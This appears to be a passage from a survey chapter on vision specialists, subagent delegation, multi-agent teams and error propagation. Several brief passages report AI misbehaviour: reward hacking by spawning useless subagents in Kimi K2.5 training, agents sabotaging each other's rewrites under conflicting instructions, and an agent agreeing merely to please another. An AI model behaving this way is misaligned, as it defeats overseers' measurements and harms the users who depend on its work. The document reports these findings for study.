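At first, general models were far behind the best specialists. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o and its rivals trailed them on every task tested. In object detection, GPT-4o scored 31.9 on a standard measure that rewards finding objects and drawing tight boxes around them, while the specialist Co-DETR scored 80.2. GPT-4o was bad at giving coordinates, so the researchers had it name the objects first. Software then cut the picture into a grid, had GPT-4o pick the squares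 that contained part of the object, discarded the rest and repeated the process on what remained. This method can't produce very tight boxes. When the researchers imposed the same limits on Co-DETR, its score fell to 51.5, so the method accounted for much of the gap but not all.

Fourteen months later, *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared six general models with specialist models and with people across 34 visual abilities. This time a general model, GPT-6 Astra, beat the specialist in detection, though on different tests from those used in 2025. The table shows some of the results.

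| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Other general models | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects | 89.1 | 31.1 to 87.0 | 78.4 |
| Outlining objects | 81.3 | 41.3 to 70.9 | 77.0 |
| Estimating depth (error, lower is better) | 0.63 | 0.82 to 1.29 | 0.44 |
| Reconstructing a scene in 3D (error, lower is better) | 1.40 | 1.72 to 1.96 | 0.61 |
| Restoring damaged images (decibels) | 17.7 | 17.2 to 17.5 | 30.7 |
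| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 14.1 to 23.1 | 57.1 |
| Locating objects in satellite images | 26.4 | 11.2 to 20.2 | 75.5 |

General models were best at interpreting pictures and worst at measuring or reproducing them exactly. The exceptions were mostly in expert fields such as pathology, where the models could often find a cell nucleus in an image but not identify its type.

How much a specialist helps also depends on the model calling it. Claude Fable 5 scored 31.1 in detection, so a detector that scores 78.4 would probably help it a great deal. Astra would get worse results from the same detector than from its own detection. Rasheed and colleagues found that giving general models specialist tools closed some of the gaps, but the benefit varied from task to task.

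Specialised vision models are merging into more general ones. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) describes Vision Banana, a model built from an image generator. It scored 69.9 at labelling each part of street scenes, compared with 65.2 for SAM 3, a leading specialist in outlining objects. Neither was trained on that dataset, and a model that was trained on it scored 84.2. Vision Banana scored 73.8 at outlining the object described by a phrase, about the same as the 73.4 that SAM 3 scored when working with the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (2026) similarly reports that a model built on video generation performed about as well as leading specialists after training on 7 to 500 times less data.

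*Iris-Z* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a general image model overtakes depth specialists once it is large enough, and attributes the improvement to scale rather than to any design specific to depth. If so, the specialists' lead in the depth row of the table may not last. The evidence for all three models comes from their own developers, and *Iris-Z* notes that Vision Banana is not available for others to test.

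None of the three is a language model, so a language model could still call one as a tool. The language model would then need only one vision model, instead of the 22 that Visual ChatGPT needed. Researchers are also still working on programs that call separate vision models. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) kept Gupta and Kembhavi's framework and used DeepSeek-V3 to write the programs.

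### When a specialist is still worth calling

The clearest reason for a general model to call a specialised one is accuracy. It should do so to find small objects in satellite images, for example, because the best general model in Rasheed and colleagues' comparison scored about a third as much as a specialist. But a model that does a task badly is also bad at checking the answer, so specialists add the most where the general model is least able to check their work. A general model that can process images would probably detect the error if a captioning model labelled a tiger as a zebra, but it is much less likely to do so if a pathology model names the wrong type of cell.

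A specialist model can be worth using even when it is no more accurate than a general model, because it can be cheaper and faster. Rasheed and colleagues ran each general model at its strongest suitable reasoning setting, which takes more computation per image than a small detector needs. If a city wanted to count the cars in 10,000 traffic photographs, a general model could look at every photograph, which takes 10,000 runs of a large model, or it could write one short program that runs a detector on each photograph and adds up the counts. Using a program saves little for a single photograph, because the language model still has to write the program and read the result. Shen and colleagues listed the time spent on repeated language-model runs as one of HuggingGPT's limitations.

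Some specialised models work with data that general models handle poorly in any form, such as protein structures or the grids of numbers in a weather forecast. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*, Swanson, Wu and colleagues (2025) used language models to design nanobodies, small antibody fragments that can attach to a virus. One language model led a team of others through a series of meetings, and a human researcher gave high-level feedback. The language models chose to combine ESM, a model trained on protein sequences, with AlphaFold-Multimer, which predicts how proteins fit together, and Rosetta, a conventional program for modelling molecules. They wrote code to use these tools, which made the predictions. The procedure produced 92 designs. In laboratory tests, two bound better to recent variants of the virus and still bound strongly to the original. The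 tests were essential because neither the language models nor the researcher could have told from the predictions alone which designs would work.

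## Delegating work to other language models

The language models in the nanobody project called on one another as well as on specialised models. Delegation like this is now common in coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. A language model is an unusual tool because it takes instructions in prose and can search, run code and change its plan before it replies.

### Four ways to share out a task

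Suppose a user asks which of 40 councils have raised their parking charges this year, and wants a link to the evidence for each.

A router reads the request and picks one model to do the whole task. It might send this question to a large model and a question about a single council to a small one. A cascade tries a cheap model first. If a check suggests the cheap model's answer is unreliable, a more expensive model takes over the whole task.

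An orchestrator is a language model that splits a task among subagents. To research forty local councils, it might assign five to each of eight subagents and combine their reports into one table. Peer agents divide the work without an orchestrator. Eight peers might use a shared message board to agree which councils each will take, and to post a link when one of them finds a page that covers a whole county.

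Routers and cascades still need one model that can do the entire task. Gu and Lin (2026) point out in *Delegent* that a very small model can rarely do this. An orchestrator can instead give the small model just the easy parts, while a stronger model plans the work and writes the answer.

### What a subagent receives and returns

An orchestrator starts a subagent with an ordinary tool call. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SearchSwarm*, gave a research agent a tool named `call_sub_agent`, which takes a written assignment called a brief. For the parking question, a call might look like this:

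```
{"name": "call_sub_agent",
 "input": {"brief": "Find out whether these five councils have
   raised parking charges since 1 January: [names]. The user wants
   a table of 40 councils, so report on each one separately. News
   articles often give the wrong date, so prefer the councils' own
   budget papers. Include a link for every finding."}}
```

The scaffold starts a new model run with this brief, some standing instructions and a set of tools. The subagent then goes through its own cycle of calls and results. Lan and colleagues write its record as

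$$H^{\text{sub}} = (b, (\tau_0, a_0, o_0), \dots, (\tau_S, a_S, o_S), r),$$

where $b$ is the brief, each bracket holds a thought, an action and the observation that came back, and $r$ is the final report. The main agent receives only $r$. It cannot see the subagent's searches, and the subagent cannot see the main agent's conversation with the user.

The brief therefore has to contain everything the subagent needs to know about the job. When Lan and colleagues' briefs contained only an instruction, subagents tended to search aimlessly or recheck facts that the main agent had already confirmed. The researchers told the main agent to explain why the subtask mattered, what it had established, and which approaches had failed. They also required subagents to give a source for every important conclusion in their reports, so that the main agent could check it. For search tasks, Gu and Lin automated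 part of this check with a scaffold that notes whether each line of evidence appears word for word in the cited document. This catches invented quotations, but a subagent can still misunderstand a real one.

The subagents in *SearchSwarm* have the same search, browsing and code tools as the main agent, but they lack `call_sub_agent`, so they cannot start their own subagents. *MS-Eval*, a test of delegation by Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), used narrower sets of tools. Subagents that explored information could only read, while those that prepared reports or edited records could also write.

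The main agent and its subagents can run on the same model or on different ones. Lan and colleagues use one model for both and describe the arrangement as a single agent that manages its own context. Gu and Lin use a large commercial model for the main agent and a small model on local hardware for the subagents.

### Why a separate context helps

If each council in the example requires five web pages of 2,000 tokens, a single agent would collect 400,000 tokens, more than the 128,000 that fit in the main agent's context window in *SearchSwarm*. Eight subagents would collect 50,000 each, within their limit of 64,000. If each wrote a report of 500 tokens, the main agent would receive 4,000 tokens.

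Smaller contexts can also be cheaper, because a model processes its whole context again at every step. If a single agent with a large enough window read the 200 pages one at a time, it would process 2,000 tokens after the first page, 4,000 after the second and 400,000 after the last, or about 40 million in total. The eight subagents would process about 5 million in total. The difference in price is smaller, since providers charge less for text they have recently processed. Gu and Lin paid $2 per million tokens for new input and $0.10 for repeated input. At those prices, the reading would cost about $4.80 for the single agent and $1.30 for the subagents, excluding the models' output.

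A short context may also improve a model's judgement. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has a second agent review Devin's code, and found that the review worked best when the two agents shared no context beforehand. Yan gives two reasons: models make poorer decisions as their context grows, and a reviewer that hasn't seen the instructions is more likely to question a mistake in them.

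The drawback is that a report leaves things out. A subagent might notice that a council has extended its charging hours without raising the price, but omit this because the main agent asked only about prices. The main agent would then not know to ask about the hours.

### Training a model to delegate

Many early systems relied on prompts to make models work together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that this was unlikely to last, and several projects have since trained models to delegate.

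Agent Swarm, a feature of Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.5, uses reinforcement learning to train a main agent that delegates work to subagents. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), explains that training the whole team at once is difficult because a reward for the final result gives every subagent the same credit, even one that made a mistake, just as it credits needless tool calls. Moonshot AI therefore runs the subagents on fixed earlier versions of the model and adjusts only the main agent's weights. The main agent then receives a subagent's report as another observation, like a search result.

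The reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}} .$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the result of the task. Training on it alone tends to produce a main agent that does everything itself, so $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards starting subagents. But a model can hack that reward by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. A main agent could presumably still earn $r_{\text{finish}}$ by handing out trivial subtasks, but $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the result.

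Moonshot AI also limits the number of critical steps, which approximate how long the user has to wait:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big).$$

At each stage $t$, the formula adds the main agent's own steps to those of its slowest subagent. If the main agent takes one step to start eight subagents and each takes 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 steps. If one subagent takes 90 steps and the other seven take 20 each, the stage counts as 91, even though the subagents take ten fewer steps in total. The limit therefore encourages the main agent to divide the work evenly.

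According to Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, an Agent Swarm can have up to 100 subagents and take up to 1,500 coordinated steps. Moonshot reports that on searches that had to cover many sources, the swarm was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and its F1 score rose from 72.8% to 79.0%.

Lan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on records of good delegation. They first wrote instructions that led existing models to delegate well, then recorded those models as they answered research questions. They kept a main agent's record only if its final answer was correct, and discarded records with repeated calls or invented citations. For some records, they paired a strong main agent with weaker subagents, because unreliable reports forced the main agent to plan more carefully and check more of what it received.

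The resulting model scored 68.1 on BrowseComp, a test that requires finding obscure facts on the web, while the model it was built from scored 43.4. This difference may overstate the value of delegation, because the original model had no method for managing its context. MiroThinker-1.7-mini, a model of similar size from a team that trims the context in simpler ways, scored 67.9.

*Uno-Orchestra* combines an orchestrator with a router. Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Uno-Orchestra*, trained a model with 7 billion weights to split a task and, in the same output, choose which of nine commercial models should do each part and how. It can also answer a simple question directly. After fine-tuning on about 61,000 recorded examples, the model practised with reinforcement learning on harder questions, with the reward

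$$R = b\,[(1-\alpha) + \alpha(1-\hat{c})] + (1-b)\,S .$$

Here $b$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\hat{c}$ is the cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and $S$ is a small reward, at most 0.10, for a well-formed plan. With $\alpha$ set to 0.1, a correct answer earns between 0.9 and 1.0, depending on its cost, and a wrong one earns at most 0.1, so the model cannot get a high reward for cheap but wrong answers. Cui and colleagues also hid the names of the commercial models during this stage and reshuffled their labels, so the orchestrator had to judge each model by its work instead of its reputation. The orchestrator averaged 77.0% over 13 benchmarks, about 16% above the best competing workflow, at roughly a tenth of the cost per question.

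### Measured gains and costs

Anthropic reported in 2025 that its multi-agent research system, in which Claude Opus 4 delegated to subagents running Claude Sonnet 4, outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal research test. Part of the gain may have come from using more tokens, since multi-agent systems typically used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents used about 4 times as many. According to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks because of duplicated context, messages between agents, and summaries.

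Later tests separate some of the causes. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared models as orchestrators on 400 problems of eight types. The orchestrator could not use tools or solve the problem itself, so it had to rely on subagents, whose models it could choose from a pool. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 33.05 as an orchestrator and 23.76 when it worked alone. Its score on wide web searches rose from 7.01 to 19.05, but its score on downloading batches of files fell from 40.11 to 34.30. Some of the overall gain may have come from the other models in the pool. GPT-5.4 was the best orchestrator, averaging 50.49, but *SwarmBench* did not test it alone, so the results don't show whether delegation helps a strong model.

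Another model graded how well each orchestrator had divided the work, assigned it and combined the results. The orchestrators were consistently weakest at combining results. Running more subagents at once did not reliably save time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents in parallel, but Gemini 3 Flash gained the most speed with a moderate number.

Ding and colleagues compared strong models with and without subagents on 166 office and research tasks. With subagents, Kimi K3 solved 10.2 percentage points more tasks and cost $0.40 less per task. Qwen3.8-Max improved by the same amount but cost $1.00 more per task. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 solved fewer tasks with subagents, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cost rose by $4.20 per task. The researchers built their test on Kimi's coding scaffold, whose delegation tools may have suited Kimi's model better than the others.

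Much of the difference comes from how well the models choose when to delegate. Ding and colleagues marked 77 of the tasks as ones that a single agent could handle efficiently. GPT-5.6 Sol delegated work on 93.5% of these and Kimi K3 on 16.8%, though Kimi K3 also failed to delegate on half of the tasks where subagents should have helped. The subagents' descriptions also affected these decisions. Changing them from general to specialised cut the share of opportunities to delegate that DeepSeek V4 Flash missed from 52.8% to 16.8%, but raised its rate of needless delegation from 9.0% to 57.1%.

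Even when the researchers gave DeepSeek V4 Flash an ideal plan for each task, it solved only about as many tasks by delegating as it did alone. Its scores imply that delegating took about 13% fewer critical steps but cost roughly three times as much.

Some of the apparent benefits of subagents did not come from delegation. Ding and colleagues found 625 cases in which the version with subagents did better than the single agent, either by solving a task the single agent failed or by solving it more cheaply or in fewer steps. In 305 of them, the main agent had not delegated anything. Its different instructions may have helped, or the two attempts may have differed by chance. In the rest, the improvement came mainly from keeping bulky material out of the main context and working on several subtasks at once. When delegation turned a success into a failure, the most common reason was that a subagent's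 failure carried through to the final result.

Delegation can save money if the subagents are cheap enough. Gu and Lin had GPT-6.1 Sol lead 50 long tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and hand the routine work to a small model. The costs in the table are relative to the first cell and include only what they paid for GPT-6.1 Sol, not the cost of running the small models.

| Model running the subagents | Ordinary instructions | With added advice on what to delegate |
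|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 solved, 100% of cost | 34 solved, 60% of cost |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 solved, 55% of cost | 29 solved, 33% of cost |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 22 solved, 51% of cost | 30 solved, 34% of cost |

In the top left cell, GPT-6.1 Sol already started subagents on 98% of the tasks, so the experiment compares cheap subagents with expensive ones, not with a single agent. The added advice accounts for about three fifths of the saving. It mattered most for MiniCPM5-2B, which is small enough to run on a laptop and solved none of the 30 tasks it tried alone. With only 50 tasks, a difference of a few solutions between cells could be due to chance. At commercial prices, running Qwen would have raised its total cost from 33% to 38%. The median task took 38 minutes instead of 25 because the local hardware was slower.

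### The case for one agent

Yan (2025) argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that splitting work among agents makes systems fragile. His example is a request to copy the game Flappy Bird. One subagent has to make a background with green pipes, and another has to make a bird that moves up and down. The first misinterprets its task and draws something like Super Mario Bros., while the second makes a bird that moves the wrong way. The main agent then has to combine two pieces that don't fit together.

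Yan argued that giving both subagents the original request would not be enough, because in a real conversation many earlier messages and tool results affect what the request means. He therefore recommended sharing the agents' full histories. But this does not solve the problem when agents work at the same time, because each makes unwritten decisions, such as choosing a visual style, that the other cannot see until both have finished.

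Yan preferred a single agent that does everything in order. When a task becomes too long for the agent's context window, another model can condense the history into the important events and decisions. Condensing the history can also lose information, and Yan called it hard to get right. But the condensed history comes from one sequence of decisions, so it avoids the conflicts that arise when several agents decide things separately.

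By April 2026, Yan had come to favour some uses of several agents, as long as only one of them writes and the others search, review or advise. Cognition's reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin proposes, and about 58% of these bugs are severe. Yan does not say how many of the reviewer's reports are false alarms.

Cognition had less success when it let a cheap model call an expensive one for help. SWE-1.5, its own fast model, was too weak to recognise when it needed help or what to request. The method worked better between strong models with different skills. Cognition has also built a version of Devin that manages other Devins on large projects, but the managers gave overly detailed instructions about unfamiliar code and assumed that their subagents had information they had never been given.

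Anthropic similarly advises developers to use several agents only where they bring a clear benefit that justifies the cost, and its *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) suggests starting with the simplest arrangement that could work.

### Agents as peers

An orchestrator can treat a subagent as a tool, with one request and one reply. Agents that work as peers may need to exchange messages throughout a task, and they may belong to different companies. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol in 2025 to give such agents a common format. An agent publishes a card that describes its skills and how to reach it. Another agent can then send it a task, follow its progress, answer its questions and receive the result, without access to the first agent's memory or tools. The Model Context Protocol mainly connects an agent to tools and data, so a system can use both protocols.

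Agents that share a common format can still fail to tell each other what matters. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were spread among them. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

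Peers did better at finding security flaws, where one agent's mistake does not spoil another's work. Anthropic gave 45 Claude Mythos Preview agents a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to examine. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. However, the independent agents were told to search only the core code of each project, and about half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Within the core code, both methods found a similar number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so using both would have found more than either alone.

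The agents struggled when their work had to fit together. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 to build a text-based fantasy game. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files, but most of their changes were never added to the shared program. Those running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mainly by working in separate files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still had most of their changes accepted. All the games were bad, and naming one agent as chief executive made little difference.

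Conflicting instructions caused worse problems. When Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other, agents running every model it tested began to sabotage each other's work. Mythos 5 agents ended 98% of these conflicts with a truce. Most conflicts between Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents ended by force or never ended.

### Which tasks suit several agents

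The length of a task is a good first guide to whether delegation will save money. In Gu and Lin's coding experiments, cheap subagents cut the main model's cost to about 60% of the original on tasks it could finish alone in fewer than 25 calls, but they raised the cost on 11% of those tasks. On tasks that needed more than 200 calls, they cut the cost to about a quarter and never raised it.

Delegation also saves more when the task requires more reading. When the main model could search a collection of files for matching lines, delegation reduced its cost only to 63%. When it had to open whole documents, its cost fell to between 25% and 31%, because the subagents did most of the reading. The total number of correct answers stayed the same, at 663 of 694. The parking question is a good candidate for delegation because it requires reading many pages and the findings for one council don't depend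 on those for another.

It is better for one agent to write a whole program or document, because every part has to agree with the rest. That agent can still delegate research and checking, as GPT-6.1 Sol did in Gu and Lin's experiments. On a typical DeepSWE task, its Qwen subagents searched the code about 24 times, read about 30 files or parts of files, and ran the tests 12 times. They also wrote about four files, nearly all temporary scripts, while GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the final code.

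## How errors add up or cancel in a chain of models

A subagent that reads files or runs tests for another model can return a mistake, and the next model may build on it. Suppose a task passes through ten models in turn. Each gets its step right 95% of the time, and one error anywhere spoils the result. If the errors are independent, so that a failure at one step makes failure at another neither more nor less likely, the chain succeeds with probability

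$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60 .$$

With steps that are right 99% of the time, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

Checking each step can help almost as much as using better models. Suppose a checker catches 80% of failures, never rejects a correct result, and allows one retry. Each step then succeeds with probability

$$0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.988,$$

and the chain of ten succeeds about 89% of the time. False alarms cost some of this gain. If the checker also rejects 10% of correct results, some retries replace a right answer with a wrong one, and the chain's success rate drops to about 84%.

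### What the chain calculation assumes

Real steps are rarely independent, but this may not hurt a chain. Some tasks are hard at every step, so failures cluster on them and fewer of the other tasks fail. If each of ten steps fails on 5% of tasks, the chain succeeds 95% of the time when all the steps fail on the same tasks, and 50% of the time when no two steps fail on the same task. The 50% figure is the worst case, because a chain cannot fail more often than the sum of its steps' error rates. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves a bound of this kind that holds even when each step's error rate depends on everything that came before.

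The assumption that later models never repair an error can matter more. If each model repaired 30% of the errors it received and spoiled 5% of the correct work, the chain would end with a correct result about 86% of the time, compared with 60% if no errors were repaired. These rates have to be measured. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how each agent responds to errors in its input, then combines the measurements to predict how strongly errors spread through the whole system.

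The retry calculation also assumes that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. That is reasonable if a connection dropped or the model happened to pick a wrong word. It is wrong if the speech recogniser returned "fifteen" because someone coughed during the recording, since the second attempt uses the same recording.

### Voting and shared errors

Correlation between errors matters much more when models vote. Take three models that each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make errors on the same questions, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single model.

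Voting can also be less accurate than using a single model. If three models are each right on 80% of questions and their errors always come in pairs, two of the three are wrong on 30% of questions, and the majority is right on only 70%. With the same individual accuracy, the majority is always right if no two models ever err on the same question.

One way to express the effect of shared errors is to convert $N$ votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

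$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses this formula for repeated attempts at competition mathematics. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 votes. Telling the model to use a different strategy on each attempt seemed a natural remedy, but it did not work.

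Measured correlations are often higher than 0.3. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) found values between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated samples from one model. By the formula, even an unlimited number of samples at 0.53 would be worth fewer than two independent votes. If the model favours a wrong answer, more samples make that answer more likely to win the vote.

Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits how much it helps to combine them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often,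 and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A developer who picks the most accurate models for a panel is therefore picking models that, when wrong, are more likely to give the same wrong answer.

Two 2026 papers also found that different models tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models on judging which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with an open-weight one, whose weights anyone can download, lowered the correlation to 0.07. But the open-weight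 judges were less accurate on this test, and the more independent panel's vote was not always more accurate.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting gave no way to tell which model was right.

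Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that the share of questions that every model gets wrong limits how accurate a vote, router or cascade can be, because these methods can only return an answer that one of the models gave. In a pool of 67 models, all of them failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. This was only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

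Chen's routers improved little, if at all, on the best single model. On a mixed set of questions, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and choosing the right model for every question would have scored 96.7%. The best trained router achieved about 9% of that possible gain, which could have been chance. When Chen gave GPT-5-mini a description of each model's strengths and asked it to choose, it picked the best overall model every time.

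### Discussion instead of a vote

Agents can also debate, which means they read each other's answers and revise their own. Researchers often compare a debate with one answer from one model, which credits the discussion with gains that come from having several answers. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) separates the two effects using results from Choi and colleagues (2025). Averaged over 14 pairings of a model and a benchmark, accuracy was 67.0% for one answer, 71.5% for a debate among five agents, and 74.7% for a simple vote among the answers those agents gave before the debate. The discussion therefore lowered accuracy by about three percentage points.

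A simple model explains how this can happen. Let $p$ be the share of agents that are right before a round of discussion, $a$ the share of wrong agents that the round corrects, and $b$ the share of right agents that it misleads. The round changes $p$ by

$$(1-p)\,a - p\,b,$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is above $a/(a+b)$. Say a discussion corrects 20% of the wrong agents and misleads 10% of the right ones. It raises accuracy from 50% to 55%, but lowers it from 80% to 76%. A discussion that helps weak models can therefore harm strong ones, unless the strong ones are also harder to mislead. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which criticism from peers suppressed a minority view that was correct.

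Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited nine studies of multi-agent systems. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single answer and the study also reported results for repeated sampling. In 53 of these, the team did no better than repeated sampling. If all the agents have read the same material, discussion gives them more time to think but no new information. Discussion can help more when each agent holds different facts, as in Anthropic's experiment with job candidates, but only if the agents share those facts and use them well. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own test with divided evidence, an open-weight model's debates scored below chance.

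### How teams of agents fail

Agents also fail in ways unrelated to voting, such as stopping early or repeating work. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, read the records of seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types under three headings. In the table, the shares for the headings come from an early version based on about 200 records, as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports them. The shares for the examples come from a later set of 1,642 records.

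| Heading | Share of failures, early version | Examples, with shares from the later set |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 41.8% | Repeating a finished step (15.7%), disobeying the task's instructions (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | Drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) |
| Checking the result | 21.3% | Approving wrong output (9.1%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

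These are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often the systems failed. Checking matters more than its share suggests, because a good final check could have caught many of the failures under the other two headings.

Later studies support the broad categories more than the exact percentages. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) built its own classification from 3,211 failed runs. A random sample of 50 runs was enough to find every broad category, but some rare types, such as an agent agreeing just to please another, appeared reliably only in much larger samples. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied Cemri and colleagues' scheme to newer agents and found that failures in checking were still common on coding tasks.

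The percentages depend partly on who does the labelling. Cemri and colleagues' annotators had an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators using four categories derived from the same scheme scored 0.62 when choosing the main category. When language models label failures, their labels can also depend on their instructions. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), which classified reasoning errors, a model's agreement with human annotators rose from 0.147 to 0.636 when it was given the same instructions as they were.

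The arrangement of the agents also affects which errors occur. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), agents that share one process can repeat a finished step or lose the conversation history, but these failures do not arise in the same form when each agent has its own context. The most common failure in the table may therefore have little relevance to agents that work for different owners and keep their own records.

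### When more agents help

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the broadest controlled comparison of teams and single agents. They tested up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team: independent agents whose outputs were joined together, agents under an orchestrator, peers that debated, and agents that had an orchestrator and also debated. They kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same, so that a team could not do better just by doing more work.

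The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change for two of the teams.

| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | With an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
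| Planning in a Minecraft world | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Peers did best on web searches (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Averaged over everything, using a team changed performance by −0.3%.

Financial questions suited teams because one agent could study company filings while others looked at news and operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each action depended on the one before. A single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory, and used its budget on messages about both.

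Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This rule fitted 15 of 16 further pairings of a model and a benchmark, but it is only a rough guide. On the office tasks, for example, agents working as peers did better than a single agent that already solved 62.9% of them. The statistical term behind the threshold also lost significance in a stricter analysis that accounted for having only six benchmarks. The models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest, so a single agent would now probably exceed the threshold on more of these tasks.

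Kim, Gu and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, and agents under an orchestrator by a factor of 4.4. They estimated these factors from the run records to measure the extra work that coordination failures cause. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, so independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times. The researchers attribute most of the difference in performance to coordination overhead rather than to the spread of errors.

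None of the six benchmarks includes a user who takes part in the task. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested settings that include such a user and concluded that the burden of proof is on anyone who proposes using several agents.

### Why fluent mistakes get through

A calling model can easily recognise an error message such as "file not found", because it has seen many in training, often followed by an attempt to fix the problem. But if a subagent reads last year's budget by mistake and reports, "The council raised its parking charges by 20p in April", with a link, its report looks just like a correct one. The calling model has nothing to compare the claim with unless it opens the link.

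*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that when agents pass work along in prose, they have more ways to express an error that looks valid. Software can reject a date in the wrong format or a share above 100%, but it has no comparable rule for a sentence that is plausible but wrong. Later models may make the claim sound more certain. In another of the forecasting cases in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, later stages of a pipeline produced a confident probability without checking whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance.

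Monitoring designed to detect crashes misses these failures. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that runs with wrong results often finished without a clear error signal. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studied failures in an agent system in everyday use. The system's automatic detectors all reported that everything was fine, and the failures were discovered hours or months later.

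### Checking with the same model

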